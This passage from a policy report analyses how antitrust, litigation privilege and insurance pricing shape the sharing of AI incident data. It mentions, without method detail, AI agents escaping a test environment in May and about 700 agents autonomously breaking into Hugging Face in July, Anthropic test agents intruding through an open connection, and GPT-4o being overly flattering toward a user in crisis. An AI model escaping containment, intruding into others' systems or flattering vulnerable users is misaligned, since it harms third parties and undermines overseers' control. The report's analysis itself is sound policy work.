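In both, the exclusion of "price or cost information" could keep the most useful data out of the exemption. The bill doesn't define the phrase, which antitrust cases usually use for what companies charge and what they spend to make their products. On that reading, a developer could still report that an incident caused $4 million of damage. But a plaintiff could argue that the damage is also a cost, especially when insurers exchange the figures, because claims are an insurer's main cost and the premium is its price. The exemption might therefore not cover data on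 how much an incident costs, which is the most basic question for many insurers.

The exclusion would leave such exchanges under existing law rather than make them illegal. For insurers, that law includes the McCarran–Ferguson Act, a partial antitrust exemption. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the cost of an incident does not count as excluded cost information, while keeping premiums excluded. It could also protect an intermediary-run exchange of de-identified reports for underwriting.

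### For and against an exemption

Supporters' argument is strongest where developers need to act together. Meserole testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation has helped to cut the lead to four to six months. If three American developers have similar models and only two of them limit early sales to trusted customers, a Chinese company can copy the third developer's model. All three would have to agree to limit their releases, and a court might find that agreement illegal per se. Just Security makes the same argument about government testing. A developer that gave officials 90 days with a new model instead of 30 could lose customers to a rival that did not. Agency guidance could not protect these agreements from antitrust liability.

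Those examples concern delays, however. They are much weaker reasons to exempt incident reports, which existing law mostly allows.

Ferguson, by contrast, charges that an exemption would be "moat-digging" that helps large companies keep small ones out. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share Ferguson's concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

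The bill's supporters point out that it would protect startups as well as the Forum's members. But that protection is of little use to a startup if other companies don't share information with it, and the bill would not require the largest developers to send urgent warnings to anyone else. Congress could fix this by protecting only groups that publish their membership criteria and pass serious warnings to nonmembers.

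If the leading developers agree to stop releasing models for six months, a startup outside the agreement gains time to catch up, and the harm falls on the leaders' customers. The risk of entrenching the leaders is greater when they limit a model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

Hanley and Rao (2026), of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, go further than Ferguson. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. OpenAI's decision to start joint safety work without an exemption somewhat supports their suspicion, but joint action against copiers carries more legal risk.

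The delay clause is more open to the objection that it is too broad than the information clause is. Models that write good software can often help with hacking, so companies could connect a delay of almost any advanced model to an "offensive cyber weapon". They would still have to prove their purpose if somebody sued. But the notices are secret, so customers might never learn of a delay, and then nobody outside the government would be in a position to sue. Congress could require the Justice Department to publish a summary of each notice after a few months, and could make every delay expire unless the companies renewed it.

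Other lawyers think an exemption would add little. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This is largely right for incident reports. A statement like the one from 2014 could reassure many company lawyers within months, and a business review letter could cover a permanent exchange. Supporters of an exemption answer that the same was true of cybersecurity, and Congress still found it necessary to pass the 2015 Act 20 months after the agencies' statement. The Act's passage shows that companies wanted more than guidance, but not that they shared more information afterward.

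The two clauses of the bill would be better as separate laws. The information clause poses little risk to competition, and it would help most if courts could dismiss covered suits early and if it clearly included underwriting. The delay clause would permit conduct that antitrust law may now prohibit outright, so it should have a waiting period, a time limit and some public disclosure. Neither clause would protect OpenAI from the people most likely to use its report against it, because the bill covers only antitrust claims and California sued OpenAI over the attack itself.

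## Lawsuits, secrecy and privacy as barriers to reporting

Even if antitrust law let developers share everything, their lawyers would still worry about who else might read what they wrote. On September 29, 2026, a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over the July attack. The suit alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Under a California law, defendants can't escape liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, so the case may depend on what people at OpenAI knew. A plaintiff would look for evidence of that in internal incident reports, which gives a company a reason not to write them.

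### What plaintiffs can use

Plaintiffs start with information that is already public. LASST alleges that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. METR and Redwood had published that figure after OpenAI let three researchers work on its premises for a total of six days, as described in Pacifici (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns the effect of an older model, GPT-4o, on a user in a mental health crisis. The plaintiff's lawyers quote OpenAI's later admission that the model's responses had been "overly supportive but disingenuous".

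Openness can also help a defendant. OpenAI responded to LASST's lawsuit by pointing to the technical report it had published, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). It also called the suit "completely without merit". LASST claims harm from the staff time it spent educating regulators and the public, and was not hacked, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

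Once a US civil suit gets past its early stages, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, including emails and drafts, in a process called *discovery*. Courts in most of continental Europe order much less of it. However, a new EU directive on defective products, which covers software sold from December 9, 2026, lets courts order defendants to disclose evidence.

Two American doctrines limit discovery. *Attorney–client privilege* protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with a technical consultant whom the lawyer needs to advise the client. *Work-product protection* covers documents that lawyers or their consultants prepare for a lawsuit they reasonably expect. Neither protects the underlying facts. OpenAI could refuse to hand over its lawyers' memo about the late-May warning, but the employees who saw the warning would still have to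 testify about it.

A company can lose either protection by sharing the document. Showing privileged advice to any outsider may be enough to lose the privilege, and courts disagree about whether a company that gives a document to a regulator must then give it to private plaintiffs. A developer that sends its lawyers' analysis of a failure to a rival, an insurer or an agency therefore risks also having to give it to a victim who sues.

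### How lawyers shape cyber investigations

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how these rules affect companies after a cyberattack. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who reconstruct attacks. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

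Many of the lawyers blamed recent court decisions. In 2020 a federal court refused to protect an investigator's report on a breach at the bank Capital One. The bank had hired the investigator years before the breach, and after it signed a new contract that put its lawyers in charge of almost identical work. The court concluded that the bank would have needed the report for business reasons anyway. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of investigations had produced a written report before that ruling, and more than 75% produced none afterward.

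Lawyers also changed how investigators worked. Many lawyers preferred to hire a firm that did not know the client's network, because a new firm looks more like a legal consultant. The firm then had to learn the network during the emergency. Some lawyers kept technical staff out of important calls. When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it, and one asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several wanted no written recommendations, because a client that followed only three of nine recommendations would look negligent after the next attack.

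These habits also hurt the client, whose security staff have no report to consult a year later or to show when they ask for a bigger budget. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the client's security had been good, so the worst failures are the least documented. If AI developers follow the same practice, their rivals will have the most trouble learning from the incidents that could teach them the most.

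Insurers helped create this system. A policyholder who calls the number on a cyber policy often reaches a law firm the insurer has approved. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, found that insurers negotiate prices in advance and control which response firms get work, and that a minority of firms win most of that work. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, lawyers who depended on insurers for business were the most likely to forbid a written report.

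Insurers learned very little from the attacks whose costs they covered. They almost never received written findings and usually got only a phone call. One broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them take a photo. Underwriters wanted more information, but an insurer usually also pays for any lawsuit that follows, so it too has a reason to protect the privilege. Trout and colleagues want insurers of AI agents to encourage or require structured forensic reports before they settle major claims. Under current law, the policyholder's lawyer would probably object.

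Regulators had mixed success getting information from companies. A state insurance regulator could usually get it by threatening a company's license, but AI developers have no such license. Another official said companies often assume that sharing with one branch of government means sharing with all of them. That assumption has some basis, since one lawyer reported that the FTC often asks for whatever a company has given other agencies.

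Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common a practice is or prove what causes it. A companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), describes the same avoidance of written reports, but it comes from largely the same researchers. The lawyers may also exaggerate the danger. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and a law firm that stresses privilege keeps itself in charge of the response. The advice was still being given in June 2026, when Greenberg Traurig's *Cyber Incident Response 10 Lessons Learned from Thousands of Breaches* suggested hiring investigators through a lawyer to help preserve privilege.

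### Other unwanted readers

A journalist or competitor can ask a government agency for its records. Federal law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure, and in 2019 the Supreme Court broadened that exemption by dropping the requirement to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. A developer's voluntary report to NIST would probably qualify. But NIST would decide only after someone requested the report, and a judge might disagree, so a confidentiality clause like the one in California's AI law gives developers more certainty.

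Trade secrets are valuable because competitors do not know them, and they lose legal protection if their owner fails to take reasonable steps to keep them secret. A developer therefore needs a confidentiality agreement before it explains its test methods to a rival. Sharing secrets with an agency is also risky, because agencies can leak them. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets it had promised to protect, though compensation would not make the information secret again.

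Some incidents, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's self-harm, are impossible to explain without the conversation in which they happened. This matters little for the July attack, which began in a test. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names may not be enough to protect users' privacy, because researchers have shown that people can sometimes be identified from data without names. Developers also cannot promise users that their conversations will stay out of court. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the New York Times and other plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations for their copyright cases.

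Attackers may read an incident report for ideas. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete traces of what its agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on defenses. He did not announce a lawsuit, and OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by the end of the month. Researchers could use the traces to check OpenAI's account, but the traces would also show attackers, step by step, how the agents got in. Jacobs (2026) notes in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that the traces would probably also reveal how OpenAI's systems behave when the company loosens their safeguards.

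Listed companies such as Google and Microsoft must also follow the SEC's Regulation FD, adopted in 2000, which generally forbids them to give important unpublished information to investment professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, without also telling the public. The rule does not stop a company from reporting to a regulator, and it exempts recipients who have agreed to keep the information confidential, as rivals and insurers could. An insurer that also invests in technology shares would have to keep the report from the staff who trade them.

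### Patient safety organizations

American hospitals also feared that plaintiffs would use their reports, and Congress gave them a legal privilege that does not depend on a lawyer's involvement. It passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005, six years after the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. Hospitals and other providers can send reports of errors and near misses, along with their root-cause analyses, to patient safety organizations, which are mostly private bodies that the federal health department certifies. These organizations look for patterns across hospitals and send back advice.

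Plaintiffs, regulators and people making public-records requests generally cannot obtain this material or use it as evidence. The exceptions are narrow and include one for some criminal cases. Unlike attorney–client privilege, the protection usually still applies after someone discloses the material. It does not cover a patient's medical record or anything the hospital keeps separately from its reporting system. A patient who received the wrong drug can therefore get the chart that records the dose, but not the hospital's analysis of why the nurse picked up the wrong vial.

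Courts have limited the privilege mainly where a hospital had to create a record anyway. In Tibbs v. Bunnell (2014), Kentucky's highest court refused to protect the kind of incident report that state rules required. Florida's voters had given patients a constitutional right to records of medical mistakes, and in 2017 the state's supreme court held that the federal Act did not override it. In 2024, a federal appeals court interpreted the privilege more broadly and protected documents that a Florida hospital group had created for its patient safety system but also used for other purposes. The same dispute would arise if Congress copied the Act for AI, because developers must already submit reports to California. Congress would need to specify whether a developer can claim the privilege for a document that it also uses to prepare a compulsory report.

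Evidence that the Act improved learning is mostly opinion. In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that 80% of those thought its feedback had helped to prevent harm. The department's national database of pooled reports did not open until that year, 14 years after the Act. The inspector general's office also measured harm directly by reviewing patients' records, and found that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008, shortly before the first patient safety organizations began work, and 25% in October 2018. The two reviews used somewhat different methods, and hospitals changed in many other ways, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the Act, though they make a dramatic improvement unlikely.

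### Candor and evidence

Plaintiffs lose nothing when a privilege covers a report that nobody would have written without it, such as the candid analyses that cyber lawyers now prevent. This is the usual defense of a privilege, but it fails when a company labels as protected a document it would have written anyway. The injured person then loses evidence, while everyone else learns from the incident. The threat of liability also gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, and lawsuits can produce knowledge. According to Trout and colleagues, a project that pooled medical malpractice data led to better practices that helped reduce deaths.

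Hugging Face already has its own log of the attack and OpenAI's public admissions. If it sued OpenAI for the cost of responding, it would most want to know what OpenAI's staff understood in May and who decided to keep testing.

One answer is to protect the report but not the underlying facts, as Congress did in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Plaintiffs cannot obtain a company's report to the government, or documents made solely to prepare it, but they can still demand the company's other records. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could get the agents' transcripts and the OpenAI staff's messages from May, and question the people who wrote those messages, but it could not get OpenAI's analysis of its own mistakes. It would have to pay experts to repeat that analysis, which a smaller victim might not be able to afford. The approach also fails if nobody keeps the transcripts.

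Lawmakers could instead protect the report for a limited time, but no period would satisfy both Hugging Face and OpenAI. California's computer crime statute gives a victim three years to sue, so Hugging Face would have until about July 2029. With one year of protection, Hugging Face could read the report before deciding whether to sue, but OpenAI's lawyers would know that when they edited it. Four years would let OpenAI write more freely, but Hugging Face would have to file its suit without the report. A time limit is better suited to keeping information from attackers and rivals, because software flaws and trade secrets lose their value faster than evidence does.

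The third answer is to require companies to report incidents but give the reports no protection in lawsuits. Hugging Face could then demand the report and everything behind it. But California's present duty would have given Hugging Face nothing, because it did not cover the attack. Covering more incidents and using a longer form would help, but the interviews with cyber lawyers suggest that companies would write down as little analysis as possible, and a regulator cannot easily punish a company for failing to write down an opinion.

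Protecting the report but not the underlying facts is the best of the three options, if the law also makes developers keep and disclose those facts. Schwarcz and colleagues propose something similar for cyberattacks. Their privilege would cover a company's response to an incident whether or not a lawyer was involved, and the company would keep the privilege after sharing information with insurers, regulators and business partners. In return, the company would have to publish standardized information about the incident. They would not protect security work done before an incident, because they found little evidence in their interviews that fear of lawsuits discouraged it.

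That boundary would be hard to draw for OpenAI. The escape in May came before the attack on Hugging Face but was itself an incident, so OpenAI could claim the privilege for any analysis it wrote at the time. The staff's original messages about the escape should stay available to plaintiffs either way, because they are the best evidence of what OpenAI knew.

None of the three rules helps victims who, like those Anthropic reached, do not know about an intrusion until the developer tells them.

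## What insurers can learn from incident data

An insurer has to set a price before it knows what a policy will cost. To price fire insurance, it can look up how often similar houses have burned and what the repairs cost. For AI agents, it has public databases that rarely record losses in dollars, and it often doesn't know how much its own customers use AI. Trout and colleagues call loss data the foundation of any insurance market, and CSIS wants the government to build an incident database as its first step in supporting AI insurance.

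### How an insurer sets a price

The calculation begins with the expected loss:

*expected loss = exposure × frequency × severity*

Frequency is the number of losses per unit of exposure, and severity is the average cost of a loss. Suppose a retailer's AI agent handles 2 million refunds a year, one refund in 100,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $5,000. The insurer should expect 20 claims a year, costing $100,000 in total. Trout and colleagues propose a formula in which the insurer adjusts this figure for the system's design, the customer's industry and accumulation risk, then divides by one minus its profit margin. With a 10% margin and no other adjustments, the premium is about $111,000.

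If the retailer starts handling three times as many refunds, the expected loss triples, even though the agent is no worse than before. Most insurers would not notice the change. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, most of the market sets premiums for technology companies by revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, without assessing the AI itself.

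Trout and colleagues want insurers to measure AI use directly, because incident counts alone can mislead. According to a rough index from the lead author's company, recorded AI incidents doubled each year between 2023 and 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. An insurer that looked only at the number of incidents would have raised its prices, though the data are too noisy to prove that AI became safer.

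### How little a clean record proves

If a loss has probability *p* on each of *n* independent tasks, the probability that an agent completes them all without a loss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no loss has occurred, the 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*.

After 10,000 clean refunds, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 2 million refunds a year, that rate would produce 600 claims and $3 million in losses, 30 times the expected loss in the example above.

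Insurers can't estimate the rate of incidents precisely from only a few. Anthropic's three intrusions in 141,006 test runs are compatible with a true rate from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. Even that range assumes the intrusions were independent, which they may not have been, since all three happened because someone had left an internet connection open by mistake.

Under a standard actuarial rule, an insurer needs about 1,082 claims before it relies fully on the claim frequency it has observed. With that many independent claims, the observed number has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the expected number. An insurer with fewer claims blends its own record with the average for a wider group. In one common version of the rule, the weight on its own record is the square root of (claims ÷ 1,082), so a record of 11 claims gets a weight of about 10%.

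An insurer with 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1% yearly chance of a loss, would see about ten claims a year and need 108 years to reach 1,082 claims. Twenty such insurers that pooled their records would need a little over five years.

### The Swiss Re–Waymo studies

The best example of what claims data can do for AI comes from self-driving cars. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims per mile for Waymo's driverless cars and for human drivers. Waymo knew its mileage, and Swiss Re calculated the human rate from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. The researchers adjusted the human rate for the zip codes where Waymo operated.

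The first study covered 3.8 million miles in San Francisco and Phoenix, and Waymo (2023) reported no injury claims. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.8 claims per million miles. Human drivers had about one per million miles, according to the baseline in the later study. So 3.8 million miles without a claim were just enough to suggest that Waymo was safer than human drivers, but too few to show by how much.

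The second study covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) gives these numbers:

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Newer cars have features such as automatic emergency braking, so Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

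With only two injury claims, chance could have shifted these figures considerably. The data are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 72% to 99%, though even 72% would be a large improvement over human drivers. Both claims were still open when Waymo published the results, and two are far too few to estimate the average cost of an injury reliably. Waymo also helped produce the research and had an obvious interest in the result.

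Insurers need much more data to set a precise premium for Waymo than to show that it has fewer claims per mile than human drivers. A common actuarial standard requires 1,082 claims to estimate claim frequency within 5% with 90% probability. At the rate of 11 claims in 25.3 million miles, Waymo would have to drive about 2.5 billion miles to produce that many. It had driven 200 million miles by February 2026.

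Jang (2026) also notes, in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, that each software release can abruptly change an autonomous vehicle's risk, and that results from a few cities may not carry over to a new one. Using data on 648 Waymo crashes, Jang blended each city's record with the wider average. Even though crashes are much more common than claims, the cities' own records got weights of only 12% to 46%.

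*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies like these work only for companies that publish their mileage. AI agents have no agreed equivalent of the mile. A refund and a stock trade are both tasks, but an insurer would not want to count them as equal exposure.

### What customers know and insurers don't

Suppose half of an insurer's applicants run their agents carefully and have an expected loss of $50,000 each, while the other half are careless and have an expected loss of $150,000 each. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each firm at least $100,000. Some careful firms leave because that is twice their expected loss, and the insurer loses money on the careless ones who stay. If it raises its price to make up the loss, more careful firms leave, a problem known as *adverse selection*.

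*Moral hazard* is a change in behavior after a firm buys insurance. A retailer insured against wrong refunds has less reason to check its refunds. Insurers limit this by making customers pay part of each loss, or by requiring safeguards.

The evidence of adverse selection in AI insurance is suggestive. In early 2025 the Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, surveyed 600 business customers in six countries. Firms that used generative AI often, or had suffered a severe failure, wanted insurance more. But heavy users would want more insurance even if they were careful, and an insurer that measured use could charge them more. Firms with past failures are more worrying than heavy users if the insurer doesn't know about those failures.

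An industry-wide incident rate would not help an insurer tell AI systems with strong safeguards from those with weak ones, and the two can look alike from outside. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to get copyrighted text out of leading models. The results varied dramatically between models of similar ability and age, apparently because their safeguards differed. An insurer would have to test the applicant's own system or inspect its controls.

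### One failure, a thousand claims

Insurance works because customers rarely all suffer losses at once. Suppose each of the 1,000 policyholders in the earlier example faces a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect ten a year. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 depend on the same AI model, and that their only risk is a 1% yearly chance of a fault in that model that would cost each of them $1 million.

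| | Independent losses | One shared model failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Typical year | About 10 claims | No claims |
| Money needed to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200 | About $19 million | $1 billion |
| Chance of a $1 billion year | Practically zero | 1% |

Both insurers have the same expected loss, but the second needs about 50 times as much money available. It has to borrow that money, hold it in reserve or buy reinsurance, all of which cost money, so it must charge more. Selling more policies to users of the same model makes its position worse.

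The insurer would not see the danger in its past claims. In the shared case, there is a 90% chance of ten years without a claim. That record covers only one model for ten years, so it can't rule out a yearly risk of 26%. The insurer might mistake it for 10,000 claim-free policy-years and apply the 3/*n* rule to conclude that the yearly risk was below 0.03%.

Real portfolios fall somewhere between these cases. Trout and colleagues note that developers offer several models with different weaknesses, and that most companies building applications keep a backup model from another developer. But customers can still share a cloud provider, a software tool or exposure to a court ruling that makes them all liable. A developer can also change a model for everyone at once. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, then withdrew it about a week later after users complained.

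Insurers mainly control accumulation risk by setting low coverage limits and refusing to cover failures at the company that supplies the model. This exclusion can be hard to enforce, because without good logs nobody may be able to tell whether the model or the customer's own settings caused the loss.

### The market in late 2026

Many insurers have prepared to leave AI out of their ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, CSIS reports. W. R. Berkley filed an exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover because of an accusation alone. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed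 that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

Insurers don't always use the exclusions they get approved. AIG, for example, obtained one but said it had no plans to apply it. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in silent coverage as of March 2026. Customers may overestimate what that coverage is worth. More than 60% of the medium and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed they were already insured against generative AI risks.

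The table CSIS uses to illustrate the retreat is weak evidence of it. The table covers 14 AI risks and eight kinds of policy, and about 80% of the combinations are excluded. But it is adapted from an analysis that the insurance broker Aon published in 2023, before the new exclusions, and many of the gaps are normal, such as an employment policy not covering patent infringement.

A small number of insurers sell explicit AI cover:

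- Munich Re has offered a policy since 2018 that pays when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level.
- Armilla covers errors, hallucinations and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where the lead author of Trout and colleagues works, certifies agents and insures them for up to $50 million.
- Testudo, which is backed by Lloyd's of London, scans data on US lawsuits to find where liability is coming from. Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour.
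- AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies in 2024, but mainly for companies that develop or run their own models. A business that just uses ChatGPT may not be covered.

In China, the state-controlled insurer PICC is piloting cover for AI-generated content that infringes copyright or damages someone's reputation. In the US market, Insurance Thought Leadership calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial". Even the largest developers can't buy enough cover. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay that year to settle a single copyright case.

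In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year, according to a summary of the findings (*Gallagher Re*, 2026). Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. Underwriters can't calculate a loss rate from these answers, because one respondent might have five clients and another 500, and two might have had the same client in mind. But the answers do suggest that existing policies are already paying for AI failures.

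### The nine-part insurability test

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI:

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Concern about generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic checks, nobody knows whether failures are random |
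| **Maximum possible loss** | A worst case it can afford | One fault could disrupt many businesses |
| **Average loss** | A moderate cost per incident | Fines and misinformation could make it very high |
| Frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Uses vary and data are scarce, but enough losses should occur in the medium term |
| **Information asymmetry** | Customers who know little that it can't check | Insurers struggle to verify how customers manage AI |
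| Premiums | A price that covers costs and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to satisfy customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | AI can produce harmful or biased content |
| Legality | Clear and stable law | Copyright and liability rules are still changing |

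The Geneva Association considers the three criteria in bold the most serious problems. It rates five of the other six as posing some difficulty and one as posing very little. The association calls these ratings subjective and open to debate.

CSIS bases its case for government action on this assessment. To show how unpredictable the average loss is, it lists AI losses ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed over a chatbot's false promise to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. But the list mixes very different risks. It also includes a $25 million fraud in which criminals used faked video of a company's executives, and a claim against Google counted at the $110 million the plaintiff asked for. Car insurers cover both scratched doors and deaths by estimating each kind of loss separately. Insurers could do the same for AI if incident reports recorded the type and cost of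 each loss.

### Whether missing incident data is the main obstacle

CSIS says an incident database would help insurers estimate the frequency of losses and their average size. To deal with information asymmetry, CSIS proposes independent inspection of AI systems, and for the largest losses it proposes a government backstop. The database would therefore directly address only one of the three most serious problems. CSIS argues that the other remedies also depend on the data, which is partly true. A government needs some idea of likely losses to design a backstop, but an inspector doesn't need a database to check whether an agent has permission to move money.

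Incident data would be most useful for small, common losses such as wrong refunds. Many firms suffer them, no single loss threatens the insurer, and a few years of pooled claims could produce a usable rate. The lack of past events is unavoidable for a failure that hits every user of a model, so insurers have to work from scenarios instead.

Even for common losses, the data may not stay useful for long, because agents change quickly and lawsuits over this year's failures may take several years to settle. Trout and colleagues conclude that models based on past losses will always lag behind. This is a bigger problem for data on how often losses happen than for data on how large they are. A court's award for a leaked medical record depends little on which model leaked it, and insurers already have decades of claims for similar human mistakes.

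Trout and colleagues would have insurers rely heavily on tests. An insurer would run the customer's agent on realistic tasks to estimate how often it fails, and have experts attack it to find out how bad a failure could be. These tests measure the current system rather than last year's. But according to Insurance Thought Leadership, Gallagher Re wrote in June that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose".

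An insurer can't predict claims from a test score alone. If an agent gives a wrong answer in 2% of tests, and one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a claim, the insurer should expect one claim per 50,000 answers. If one wrong answer in ten leads to a claim, it should expect one per 500. Claims records could show which rate is right, so tests and loss data are more useful together than either is alone. Munich Re's policy avoids the problem by paying out on the measured performance itself.

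Insurers have also priced new risks with very little data. According to Trout and colleagues, early nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which a later study found roughly right. A government report from the same period had estimated one per 20,000. But the insurers had engineers who inspected the plants, and a reactor changes much more slowly than an AI agent.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that there is much of an obstacle. In May 2026 they argued that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market will form, as one did for cyberattacks. CSIS, which describes their argument, accepts that recent events give it some support. Several insurers have started to sell AI cover without government help, and Gallagher Re's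 survey is also consistent with their argument.

The cyber insurance market is a less comforting precedent than Abraham and Sharkey suggest. It took about 20 years to mature, and Trout and colleagues cite estimates that it covers between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses. Abraham and Sharkey are probably right that a market for AI insurance will form without a public database, but it is much less certain that it will cover most of the losses. Insurers that can't estimate a risk usually set low limits and broad exclusions, both of which are already common in 2026.

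## How incident data could reach insurers

Insurers could learn more about AI losses by pooling records of the claims they pay. US law already lets them do this, but an insurer that sells a new kind of policy often wants to keep its records from competitors. Pooled claims would also leave out events like the July attack, which apparently led to no claim. To learn about those events, insurers need reports from the companies involved, but a developer that expects a report to raise its premium has a reason not to send one.

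### What the McCarran–Ferguson Act allows

In 1944 the Supreme Court decided that federal antitrust law applied to insurance, in a case against almost 200 fire insurers accused of fixing prices. Congress responded the next year with the McCarran–Ferguson Act, which exempts insurers' conduct from most federal antitrust law if the conduct is part of the "business of insurance", state law regulates it, and it does not involve a boycott, coercion or intimidation.

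Trout and colleagues conclude that antitrust law does not stop US insurers from pooling claims data. A small insurer has too few claims to set a sensible price alone, so pooling past claims to estimate future ones is close to the core of what Congress meant to protect when it exempted insurers from federal antitrust law. Lawmakers have kept allowing the practice even when they narrowed insurers' exemptions. California's voters put insurers under state antitrust law in 1988 but let them go on sharing past claims data if the state's insurance commissioner could also have it. Congress took the federal exemption away from health insurers in 2021 but let them keep pooling records of past losses. The EU had a blanket exemption for such pooling until 2017, and insurers there must now judge for themselves whether an exchange complies with Article 101.

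The exemption is much less useful for exchanges that include AI developers. In 1979 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to an insurer's agreements with pharmacies about drug prices, partly because pharmacies are not in the insurance business. AI developers are not in that business either, so if several of them exchanged incident reports through a shared insurer, the arrangement might not be exempt.

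The limit on boycotts could matter too. In Hartford Fire v. California (1993), 19 states and many private plaintiffs alleged that insurers and reinsurers had conspired to make other insurers sell narrower liability policies. The Supreme Court held that refusing someone unrelated business to force policy terms on them is a boycott, but merely agreeing on the terms is not. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to press insurers to adopt minimum requirements for AI cover. A reinsurer can do that on its own, but a group of reinsurers that threatened to withdraw an insurer's hurricane cover over its AI policies would be exposed to antitrust liability.

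### How statistical agents combine claims

In older kinds of insurance, a *statistical agent* collects claims records from many insurers on behalf of state regulators. The insurers all use the same codes to record the type of business, the exposure, the premium and the amount paid. The agent checks and totals the records, then adjusts for claims that are still open. It divides the expected claims by the exposure to get a *loss cost*, which leaves out expenses and profit.

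In the earlier example of a retailer's refund agent, expected claims of $100,000 on 2 million refunds give a loss cost of five cents per refund. One insurer might add 30% for expenses and profit and charge 6.5 cents, while another adds 50% and charges 7.5 cents. The two insurers use the same estimate of the risk but still compete on price. The Insurance Services Office, a statistical agent that also writes policy language, published complete prices until around 1990, when it switched to loss costs.

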